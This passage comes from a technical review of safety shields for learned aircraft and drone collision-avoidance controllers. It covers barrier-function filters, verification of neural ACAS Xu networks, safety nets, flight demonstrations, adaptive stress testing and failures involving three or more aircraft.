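A longer look-ahead time would also have worked here, but no fixed time suits every speed. Four seconds is enough at a closing speed of 12.5 m/s but too short at 20 m/s. At that speed, the fallback needs 80 m to brake, and a monitor that runs once a second could leave it as little as 60 m.

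The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback is certain to succeed. The backward reachable set contains the states from which no manoeuvre can avoid a collision, and engineers compute it by working backwards from the collision. If the fallback is weaker than the aircraft's best manoeuvre, some states belong to neither set. For example, a fallback that only brakes could not avoid a collision from a gap of 125 m, but a drone that could also turn might.

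Real monitors have only approximate starting positions. Miller and colleagues describe designs that replace the single simulated path with a reachable set, which contains every position the aircraft could occupy given that uncertainty. This removes one source of error, but the monitor must still compare the reachable set with the recoverable set.

Computing that set for a realistic aircraft takes a lot of computing time because the work grows very quickly with the number of variables. Singletary and colleagues avoid this on the F-16 by simulating the backup manoeuvre during flight. A state counts as safe if the simulated manoeuvre stays within all limits for a fixed time and ends in a condition that the aircraft can hold indefinitely. Without that last requirement, a manoeuvre could pass the check and then break a limit one second after the simulated period ends.

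### Barrier functions and the designer's setting

An action filter intervenes more gradually. It allows an action only if its control barrier function *h*, the margin that must stay non-negative, satisfies

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now),

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *h* is non-negative now, the right-hand side is non-negative too, so *h* stays non-negative at the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step. With *γ* = 0.2, as in Zongo and Wei's filter, a margin of 20,000 can fall no lower than 16,000 after one step and 12,800 after two. It can approach zero but never cross it.

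The proof is short, and the difficulty lies in choosing *h*. A common choice for two aircraft is

*h* = |*r*|² − *D*² + *α* (*r* · *v*),

where *r* is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, *v* is their relative velocity, *D* is the distance to keep and *α* is a weight in seconds. The product *r* · *v* is negative when the aircraft are closing.

Suppose two drones are 300 m apart and flying straight at each other at a combined 40 m/s, and *D* is 100 m. Then |*r*|² − *D*² is 90,000 − 10,000 = 80,000, and *r* · *v* is −300 × 40 = −12,000. With *α* = 5 seconds, *h* is 80,000 − 60,000 = +20,000, which counts as safe, but with *α* = 10 seconds it is 80,000 − 120,000 = −40,000, which counts as unsafe.

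This is because *α* sets how quickly the aircraft may use up their spacing. Let *b* be |*r*|² − *D*². It changes at a rate of 2(*r* · *v*), so *h* ≥ 0 means that *b* may shrink by at most a fraction 2/*α* per second, which is 40 per cent at *α* = 5 and 20 per cent at *α* = 10. For the two drones, *b* is 80,000 m² and is shrinking by 24,000 m² per second, or 30 per cent, which is within the first limit but over the second. At this closing speed, the safe region ends at a distance of 241 m with *α* = 5 and 424 m with *α* = 10.

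The drones can still collide at *α* = 5 if, like Zongo and Wei's, they can only change speed, by 2.57 m/s each second and never below 7.5 m/s. Even if both slow down as hard as they can, *h* falls from 20,000 to about 14,100 in the first second. That is a loss of 30 per cent, but the filter allows only 20, so no command passes. At minimum speed the two drones still close at 15 m/s, so they will collide unless one of them leaves the line, although *h* was positive when the encounter began.

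A complete proof must therefore show that some available action meets the condition in every state where *h* ≥ 0. The formula above cannot establish this alone because it does not describe what the aircraft can do. Rowanhill and colleagues also require that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions simultaneously, which matters when one function prevents collision with another aircraft and a second enforces a geofence.

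### Neural versions of ACAS Xu

Attempts to shrink ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, provide the clearest evidence that learned controllers need a shield. Its table of penalties was originally hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to about 2 gigabytes by deleting entries where values barely changed, but that could still be too much for certified hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which cut storage to a few megabytes.

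Early checks on these networks were open-loop, meaning that they examined a single decision. For example, a check might verify that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But a network could pass every such check and still cause a collision through a series of decisions. Closed-loop verification covers the whole encounter, with the aircraft moving and the network choosing a new command at every step.

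Bak and Tran favored the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every turn command instantly, and a single intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They divided all possible NMAC states into 1.27 million small blocks. For each block, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the command that led to the NMAC.

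They repeated this until either no earlier states remained or the earlier states reached a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the networks had not yet started to act. In the first case, the block is unreachable. In the second, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding to see whether the collision was real.

The first real collision appeared in under a minute. In one case, the ownship was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. This is an induced NMAC, and Bak and Tran point out that a good risk ratio can hide such cases. In another, the command changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC. At that moment, the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, although the real geometry had hardly changed.

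The method could prove safety only for part of the operating range. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no way to reach a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The guarantee applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so an operator would have to build the rounding into the real system.

Other studies reached more favourable results under narrower conditions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, verified ten encounters at a single altitude, using the five networks for that situation. In each encounter the ownship could start anywhere in a box 10,000 ft by 400 ft, and two tools found it safe from every starting point. This does not conflict with Bak and Tran, because ten boxes cover a very small part of the possible encounters. When the two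 tools simulated the same starting points, their ownship positions differed by up to about 1,100 ft in one scenario, possibly because they solved the equations of motion differently. Both still reported that scenario as safe, but the difference matters because a computer proof also depends on the software that produces it.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, showed how much the assumptions matter. They trained networks on two simplified systems, one that commands climbs and descents and one that commands turns, then computed every state the aircraft could reach. They assumed that any command a network might give somewhere in a small region was possible everywhere in that region.

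The vertical system was provably safe against an intruder in level flight when the ownship's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but the proof failed at 6 ft/s². It also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, because the networks kept reversing their instructions in response to a pilot who was still following old ones. A rule against repeated reversals restored the guarantee.

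The turning system provably kept the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart if both flew exactly as modelled, but the proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert earlier, and the new version tolerated turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not verify it with position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance.

A failed proof of this kind does not show that the system is unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. The failures Bak and Tran found are stronger evidence because they replayed them on the real networks.

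Julian and Kochenderfer also explain why they needed such tight assumptions. The original table balances the probability of an NMAC against a penalty for alerting, so it accepts a small risk from unlikely manoeuvres. A proof has to rule out every NMAC that the model permits, however improbable, so they had to allow the aircraft less freedom than the table's designers had. With no alert in force, the designers let the ownship accelerate vertically at up to 10.7 ft/s², while the basic proof allowed up to 3 ft/s². A model that allows more manoeuvres covers more real encounters but is harder to prove anything about.

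### Safety nets

One remedy is to keep part of the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for the same two simplified systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They trained networks to give the best advisory for each state in the table, compared them with the table at every state, and stored the correct entry wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest state in the table. It uses the stored entry for that state if there is one, and the network's answer otherwise.

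| | Turning system | Climb and descent system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about a million bytes.) Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB (about 4,000 MiB) that a system based only on tables would need, and with the 512 MB available on a current flight management computer. Both safety nets would fit on that computer, and both respond in well under a millisecond.

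The comparison with 4 GiB overstates the memory saving, because that figure is for ACAS X and the safety nets store much smaller tables. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the two simplified tables take 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the savings are about eightfold and fivefold. Those tables also hold a score for every advisory, while a safety net returns only the best one. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory in each state would take about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the other, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage could reduce the larger net to about 20 MiB. They also expect a full-scale version to be considerably larger, so it is still unknown whether the method saves memory on the real tables.

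ACAS X also uses the scores to choose an action when there are several intruders, as Julian and Kochenderfer note. A system that drops the scores and keeps only the best advisory for each intruder has less information to resolve a conflict between two advisories.

The guarantee covers only the table's own states, where the safety net always agrees with the table. Between those states, the system rounds, whereas the original design interpolates between neighbouring entries. An earlier safety net has a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same altitude.

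Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that aircraft avoid collisions, because the safety net reproduces the table's bad advisories too. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so they could not say how many of their collisions came from poor imitation of the table. At least one looks like a design problem, because a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range and the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which no stored correction could do.

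### Evidence from flight

Boeing and Collins Aerospace have demonstrated a switching shield on a neural network for collision avoidance. In the arrangement shown in Cofer's 2023 slides, the test aircraft received a second aircraft's position by radio. When a conflict arose, the network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The shield predicted the second aircraft's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assessed whether each plan would keep the two aircraft well clear, and selected one for the autopilot to fly.

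The listed scenarios include encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is the most useful test because it checks the central claim that the shield protects the aircraft however bad the network is. Collins had already used the idea on the ground with a network that helped steer a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its engineers trained one version only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft when its predicted path strayed too far.

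Cofer does not report the number of runs or the measured separations for the collision-avoidance demonstration, or identify which scenarios the aircraft flew. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk, describes the shield used in the flights as guaranteeing the absence of unintended behaviour. A few successful runs cannot guarantee that, so any guarantee has to come from the analysis of the shield. The flights show that the parts work together on a real aircraft.

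Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, used a verification program to check a network that had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. They checked six situations in which the right response was clear, such as turning away from a head-on intruder, and in five of them found inputs for which the network did something else. They suspect that training rarely reached these situations. A flight test with a few planned encounters would probably miss them too.

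Singletary and colleagues' flights of the VISTA, a modified F-16, are better documented. The aircraft flew five times in September 2024, with a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre. It stayed within its altitude and geofence limits every time, but the measured g-load exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. The error had no consequences, but a proof based on the model doesn't account for errors of this kind.

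Near the altitude limits, the jet moved up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre, and in some tests it lost speed quickly. The model left out changes in airspeed and wind.

A human pilot flew every test, so the flights did not show how the shield works with a neural network. A geofence is also easier to guard against than another aircraft, because it is fixed and the shield knows its exact position, whereas an intruder moves and must be located with imperfect sensors. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work. It would need an evasive backup manoeuvre and a safety function based on the distance between aircraft.

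### What the proofs assume and how to test it

All these proofs depend on assumptions about the aircraft, the sensors and the traffic. The table gives the usual form of each assumption and a simulation that could show it is wrong.

| Assumption | Usual form | Simulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft model | Exact turn or braking rates, immediate response, no wind | Add lag, gusts and weaker braking, and compare each predicted margin with the real one |
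| Sensing | Perfect positions, or errors below a fixed limit | Add recorded navigation errors and missing broadcasts, and count how often the limit is exceeded |
| Other aircraft | Straight flight, or turns below a fixed rate | Use recorded flight paths for the intruder, and count how often they exceed the rate |
| Number of aircraft | One intruder | Add aircraft, and count the decisions in which no action satisfies every condition |

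The first test compares the next value of *h* that the filter predicts at every step with the value the simulator then produces. It needs less simulation than counting NMACs, because even a run without any contains thousands of these comparisons. A filter that regularly overestimates its margin has a faulty model, even if no NMAC has occurred. The simulator must use different equations from the filter, because if both move the drones by speed times time, the predictions will match perfectly and the test will reveal only programming mistakes.

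Sensor errors can use up a margin quickly. Suppose the drones in the example above are 270 m apart, but the sensors measure 300 m. At *α* = 5, the true value of *h* is 8,900, less than half of what the filter computed. Navigation errors of this size are realistic among tall buildings. Engineers can assume a maximum error in the proof, but then the filter must act earlier, and they have to test in simulation whether that maximum is high enough.

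The assumption about the intruder is the hardest to justify. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship until they collide. Every proof of this kind must therefore limit how the intruder can manoeuvre. Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system tolerated intruder turns of only 0.2 degrees per second, while an ordinary aircraft turn is about 3 degrees per second. A proof could assume that both aircraft carry the same shield and cooperate, but it would not cover encounters with aircraft that lack the shield.

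The number of aircraft a proof covers is easier to state and just as important, because a guarantee that holds for each pair can fail when a third aircraft arrives.

Rowanhill and colleagues accept that a barrier proof needs this kind of support. For each claim behind the proof, they list the evidence an applicant should collect, including more detailed simulations, checks that those simulations are valid, tests of unusual cases and expert review of the limits on wind and other disturbances. But some of that evidence is statistical, such as how often an intruder turns faster than the proof allows. That depends on the traffic, and nobody has those data yet for drones and air taxis.

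## Judging a shield by searching for failures

Encounter statistics depend on a model of the traffic, and proofs depend on limits on what other aircraft can do. Some testers instead run the controller in a simulator and use a search program to look for conditions that make it fail. They argue that random encounters are rarely dangerous, so a large statistical test spends most of its computing time on safe flights.

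There is good evidence that a search can find failures that random sampling misses. Lee and colleagues ran random sampling and a search program for equal time on a laptop, using 100 two-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS X on every aircraft. Random sampling found no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at any time limit they tried. The search found some, and found more when it ran longer.

A search also requires much less of the system under test than a proof does. The search worked on ACAS X even though the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as compiled software with a hidden internal state. A tester could search for failures in a neural network and its shield the same way, without simplifying either.

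Searching for failures can also help explain them. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) evaluated learned drone policies over 300 episodes and hypothesised that the rare collisions were due to dense traffic, where one drone's manoeuvre may confuse or delay others. A search could produce many more such collisions and show whether they share a cause.

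### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, because it is easy to produce a failure of some kind. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. Similarly, a simulated intruder with complete freedom can always hit the ownship.

The tester first chooses which random events, called disturbances, the search program will control. These can include intruder manoeuvres, sensor noise, gusts and pilot response time. The tester assigns each disturbance a probability based on data or expert judgement. The system under test runs as normal. At every step the search program picks the disturbances, and the simulator moves the aircraft and returns a score.

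At each step, the score increases by the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a likelier sequence scores higher. The final score includes a fixed bonus if an NMAC occurred, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance.

Suppose an intruder holds its speed with probability 0.9 each second, and slows down or speeds up with probability 0.05 each. With a bonus of 100 and distances in metres, three 20-second encounters would score as follows.

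| Encounter | Likelihood | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC after 3 speed changes | −10.8 | +100 | 89.2 |
| NMAC after 8 speed changes | −25.2 | +100 | 74.8 |
| No speed changes, miss by 150 m | −2.1 | −150 | −152.1 |

The top encounter is about 1.9 million times as likely as the one below it. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any NMAC, because a miss by 120 m scores better than one by 150 m.

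The tester has to choose the size of the bonus and the unit of distance carefully. With no bonus and distances in kilometres, the harmless encounter would score −2.3 and the likelier NMAC −10.8, so the search would return a safe flight.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates the encounter thousands of times and keeps a tree of the choices it has tried. Each new simulation favors branches that have scored well or have seldom been tried, then finishes with random choices. Because the search had no access to the internals of ACAS X, it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

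### What the search found in ACAS X

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting points from a model based on American radar data, favouring those likely to lead to an NMAC. They ran 2,000 simulations from each and found an NMAC from 18 of the starting points. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay, so one began its climb from below the other. In others, a pilot briefly flew against the instruction before obeying it, or a level aircraft suddenly climbed or descended into the one passing it.

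Most of these NMACs required several unlikely events to happen together, and Lee and colleagues considered them very rare in practice. Their simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction, and those alerts would make some of the sudden manoeuvres even rarer.

The search controlled only the pilots' own manoeuvres. Sensors were perfect and pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found failures caused by altimeter errors or by crews who ignore instructions. Stroeve found that both matter.

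In the three-aircraft test, the aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, all heading for the centre, and the search found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starting points. This rate is not comparable with the 18 for two aircraft, because the starting points were artificial and each search ran only 1,000 simulations.

One of the three-aircraft failures was more useful to testers than the failure count because it identified a design fault that engineers could fix. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some encounters every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received instructions to fly at the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

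### Comparing two systems

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and feeds both the same random seeds. The score rises when the first system has an NMAC and falls when the second does. It also rises with the likelihood of both flights.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting points for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best sequences from each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 contained a near mid-air collision. With the roles reversed, they found 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Several sequences can be variations on one encounter, so it is better to compare the number of starting points that led to failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

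The examples also show why each system failed. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid needless alerts, and in some encounters where it failed, TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting earlier. Some TCAS failures involved a reversal just before or after the aircraft crossed in altitude. These differences would be hard to see from the two systems' risk ratios alone.

The two copies receive the same disturbances until an aircraft manoeuvres differently in one of them. The disturbance probabilities depend on the state of the encounter, so the same seed can then produce a different disturbance in each copy, which makes the comparison less exact.

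### Searching dense traffic

Guo, Brittain and Wei, in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, adapted the idea to learned policies in dense traffic. They simulated 30 Airbus A320s per episode in BlueSky, on two crossing routes, where a learned policy without a shield gave speed instructions every 12 seconds.

Guo and colleagues built three search programs. The first sets the speeds of a few aircraft that the policy does not control, and learns to bring them close to others. The second leaves every aircraft to the policy and changes the environment, which in the experiments meant the aircraft's minimum and maximum airspeeds. The third does both. The researchers compared each program with random choices, counting the aircraft that came into conflict per episode.

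| What the search controls | Search | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds of 1 aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Speeds of 2 aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Speeds of 5 aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum airspeed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum airspeed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum airspeed, plus the number and speeds of hostile aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The top three rows are averages over 200 episodes. The other rows show the highest value each method found, which tends to favour lucky trials. A rerun at the chosen settings would give a fairer estimate.

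Assuming each conflict involves two aircraft, a single hostile aircraft caused a conflict in about 90% of episodes, compared with about half for an aircraft with random speeds. With five hostile aircraft, this advantage almost disappeared, probably because conflicts are then so common that random speeds also cause them. The search again did better than random speeds when some aircraft lost communication and held their speed, finding more failures in 11 of 12 combinations of hostile and silent aircraft.

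Conflicts between two aircraft that both follow the policy are the most informative for judging it, because neither aircraft was trying to cause a conflict. The search helped less in finding these conflicts. With two hostile aircraft, 0.34 aircraft per episode were in such conflicts under the search, compared with 0.21 under random choices. With one hostile aircraft, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17.

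The hostile aircraft score for getting close and receive the full score within 3 nautical miles, regardless of how likely their behaviour is. The results show that the policy is vulnerable to uncooperative traffic, but they don't show which failures an operator should expect. The conflicts also appear to be losses of separation, not near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

### Listing failures by hand

Engineers can also choose test cases by studying the design. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* for a proposed flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. An action filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, and a safety pilot can take over.

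They drew a diagram of every signal between the network, the filter, the aircraft and the crew. For each signal, they asked whether it could cause harm if a component sent it when it should not have, failed to send it, sent it too early or late, or sent it for the wrong length of time. They then listed possible causes and wrote a requirement to prevent each one. The analysis covered only two-aircraft encounters, was still in progress, and did not measure how often these problems occur.

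A tester can turn the list into simulations. The causes below come from the analysis, and the tests are one way to reproduce them.

| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends an unsafe command | The other aircraft reports a wrong position | Make the reported position jump |
| | The network stops sending commands, so the filter has to use the last one | Freeze the network's output during a turn |
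| | Someone enters the safe distance incorrectly | Give the filter a distance in the wrong unit |
| The filter acts too late | Its calculation takes too long | Delay its output by one or more steps |
| The filter sends no command | No safe command exists | Start the aircraft where none is available |
| | The crew switch it back on when the aircraft are already too close | Start inside the safe distance |

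A search that controls only traffic and wind would never try most of these. The two methods work well together, because the tester can use the list to choose which disturbances to add and the search to look for the combinations that matter.

### Searching for failures that the shield causes

The differential method suits a shield well, because the policy without its shield is a natural baseline. The tester would run four searches.

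| Search for an NMAC with | While avoiding one with | What a found failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The policy alone | | A weakness that the shield has to cover |
| The shielded policy | | A danger that remains, whatever its cause |
| The policy alone | The shielded policy | A failure that the shield can prevent |
| The shielded policy | The policy alone | A failure that the shield may have caused |

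Searching the shielded policy alone could easily miss induced NMACs, because if the most likely failure also happens without the shield, the search will concentrate on that one. The last search excludes failures that also happen without the shield. In the invented crossing encounter, the ownship's filter changed "speed up" to "hold" and blocked half of a plan. The last search would look for the most likely disturbance, such as the intruder slowing down a second late, that makes this correction cause an NMAC when the unshielded pair would pass safely.

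A single such failure could still be chance, because in dense traffic one correction changes everything that follows. The tester can check by repeating the encounter with slightly different disturbances. If the shielded version fails in 60 of 100 repeats and the unshielded version in 2, the shield is very probably the cause. If the two fail about equally often, the original failure was probably an accident of timing.

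The disturbances should also reach the shield's inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the planner it checks if both use the same corrupted data. Zongo and Wei's filters use the same position broadcasts as their policy, so a navigation error affects both. A tester should therefore corrupt the broadcasts before they reach either component. Adding errors only to the shield's input is a useful extra test because it shows how much the shield depends on good data.

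Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, stress-tested safety filters on a simulated humanoid robot. They added noise and delays to the distances that the filters received, and separately increased the number of obstacles. With 15 obstacles, a filter based on a control barrier function had the fewest time steps in collision, at 35. With 30 obstacles it had 106, and a different filter was best with 96. The results come from a few runs of one task on a walking robot, so they don't show how shields would perform on aircraft, but they are a good reason not to choose a shield based on tests at a single level of crowding. The study also used a fixed set of disturbances and did not search for worse ones.

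### How likely is a failure that a search finds?

The main objection to searching for failures is that finding one shows that it can happen, but not how often. Almost every system can fail in some way, so a list of failures cannot show whether a shield is safe enough.

Adaptive stress testing only partly addresses this. It gives a likelihood for each failure, but when the disturbances are continuous, that likelihood is a probability density. Densities can be used to rank similar failures, but they are not the probability of an NMAC. One of the ACAS X failures had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Lee and colleagues treat such figures as relative measures.

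Testers can also estimate the real failure rate by applying importance sampling to the disturbances. They sample from an altered distribution and weight each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in that distribution. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a shield fails only if an aircraft loses another's broadcasts for five particular consecutive seconds, and the chance of losing one in any second is 0.02. The failure rate is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, so random sampling would take about 300 million runs on average to produce one failure. If the tester raises the chance of a lost broadcast to 0.5 in each of those seconds, about 312 of 10,000 runs will fail. Weighting each failure by (0.02 ÷ 0.5)⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, and dividing the total by 10,000 again gives a failure rate of about 3 in a billion.

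*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) automates the choice of the altered distribution by training a network to pick likely causes of failure based on the current state. On four simulated systems, the method estimated failure rates more accurately than random sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

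The estimate is correct on average only if the altered distribution can produce every kind of failure. Suppose the shield in the example also fails when an intruder brakes sharply, which happens once in a million encounters. If the tester leaves the probability of braking unchanged, 10,000 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If they don't include it, the estimate will be about 300 times too low.

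This is a real risk because methods that search for failures often converge on a single one, as Delecki and colleagues note. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, add that adaptive stress testing misses particularly sparse failures. They propose searching a fast, simple simulator first and using the results to guide a slower, more realistic one, so that the search can explore more scenarios. Their early results come from a grid world, which is much simpler than air traffic.

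Dense traffic makes the estimate harder. The error of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of random choices unless the altered distribution is very good. An episode with 65 drones, each flying for 500 seconds with one disturbance per second, has 32,500 random choices. The estimate also depends on the real probabilities, so the reply to the objection is strongest for two airliners and weakest for drones and air taxis.

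### What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. When Lee and colleagues found no NMAC from 82 of their 100 two-aircraft starting points, they could not tell whether none was possible from those points or the search had missed some. A longer search might have found more, since the number of NMACs found rose with computing time. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues note that stress testing gives no guarantee because it does not cover every scenario.

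If 100 searches from randomly sampled starting points find no NMAC, then by the 3/*N* rule used for encounter counts, the same search would probably find one from no more than about 3 per cent of starting points. This limit does not apply to the rate of NMACs, and it covers only the disturbances that the search controlled.

When a search finds no failures, the tester can check the search by planting a fault in the shield, such as delaying its output by two seconds or making it ignore the second-nearest aircraft, and running the same search again. Boeing and Collins instead planted the fault in the network, to see whether their shield would catch it. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find a real one is little evidence that none exists. If it finds the planted fault quickly, the tester has some reason to think it would also have found a real fault of similar size.

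## Whether protection between two aircraft holds among three or more

Much of the evidence for shields comes from encounters between two aircraft. Delivery drones on shared routes will often fly near several aircraft at once, and researchers disagree about how well two-aircraft results apply to such traffic.

Some researchers build shields for many aircraft from pairwise ones. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) tunes its filter on simulated one-on-one encounters, then gives each aircraft one constraint per neighbour, assuming the constraints can usually be combined. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses pairwise filters for aircraft merging into a corridor and gives right of way to the one that can reach it soonest. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent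 Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea furthest, with a shield that deals with the most urgent pair first.

Others trust only tests with many aircraft. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra argue in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that rules for a pair of aircraft cannot predict the traffic patterns that emerge when one avoidance manoeuvre sets off another. Roux, Perotto and Picard report in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that splitting a crowded encounter into pairs can give catastrophic results.

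Both sides accept that pairwise protection can fail among three or more aircraft. The auction paper warns that conflicting constraints become more likely as aircraft are added, and Choi and colleagues claim a guarantee only for pairs. The two sides disagree about how often protection fails and whether a good policy can keep aircraft out of situations where it does.

### Leaky corners

Suppose three drones fly the same route in the same direction and must stay at least 100 m apart. The front drone flies at 10 m/s, the middle one at 20 m/s and the rear one at 30 m/s, with 115 m between neighbours. Each can change only its speed, by up to 2.5 m/s every second.

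Each pair of drones is safe on its own. If the middle drone brakes while the front one accelerates, they match speeds in two seconds and the gap shrinks by 10 m, to 105 m. The rear and middle drones can do the same if the rear one brakes and the middle one accelerates, but the middle drone cannot brake and accelerate at once.

No other plan works either, because the middle drone needs 200 m between the front and rear drones. Those two are 230 m apart and closing at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 190 m even if both maneuver as hard as they can to preserve it.

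Control theorists use the term "leaky corner" for a state that is inside the safe set of every pair of aircraft but outside the safe set of the whole group. A pair's safe set contains the states from which those two aircraft could stay apart. Once aircraft are in a leaky corner, at least one pair will come too close.

Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis, which can turn at most about 6 degrees per second and cannot fly slower than 60 knots. Vehicle 1 flies east at 110 knots. Vehicle 2 is 1.3 km east and 300 m north of vehicle 1, and flies south-west across its path at 110 knots. Vehicle 3 is 1.3 km east and 600 m south of vehicle 1, and flies west at 60 knots.

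If all three held course and speed, vehicles 1 and 2 would pass about 390 m apart after 13 seconds, and vehicles 2 and 3 would pass within 50 m after 18 seconds. If vehicle 2 turns right, it stays north of vehicle 3 but flies towards vehicle 1. If it turns left, it moves away from vehicle 1 but has to pass behind vehicle 3.

The pairwise filters kept vehicles 1 and 2 apart when only those two were in the simulation. With all three vehicles, the separation fell below the limit, although every pair had started inside its own safe set. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a leaky corner, a state that is safe for each pair but from which no joint manoeuvre keeps all three vehicles safe. The simulation does not prove that, because the filters handled one pair at a time and might have missed a joint manoeuvre that would have worked.

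Computing the safe set for three aircraft directly would settle such cases, but it takes a great deal of processing. Five numbers describe a pair of air taxis: the relative position (two numbers), the relative heading and the two speeds. Choi and colleagues computed the safe set for a pair in under an hour on one graphics processor. Describing three air taxis takes nine numbers. With 50 grid values for each number, the four extra numbers would make the grid more than six million times as large.

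### Keeping all but one aircraft at a distance

Choi and colleagues try to keep aircraft away from leaky corners without computing where those corners are. They first calculate a potential conflict range, the distance beyond which an aircraft can stay safe from another whatever the other does. This range is 1 m for small quadrotors that must stay 0.5 m apart, and 4,600 ft for air taxis that must stay 2,200 ft apart.

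If at most one other aircraft is inside this range, and that pair is in its safe set, the ownship can avoid all the other aircraft. It coordinates with the near aircraft, and each of the others can keep clear of the ownship however it moves. But the argument covers only conflicts that involve the ownship. The others may get in each other's way as they keep clear, and Choi and colleagues say ruling this out is an open problem.

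In flight, the learned policy proposes an action, and the shield computes a barrier function for each neighbour in sensor range. It selects the neighbour with the lowest value, which is the most urgent threat. The shield then finds the pair of actions closest to the policies' proposals that keeps the two aircraft safe from each other. Both aircraft solve the same problem, and each flies its own action from the solution.

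This works if the two aircraft pick each other. In the three-drone example, the middle drone's filter might pick the front drone and brake, even though the rear drone's filter relies on the middle drone to accelerate.

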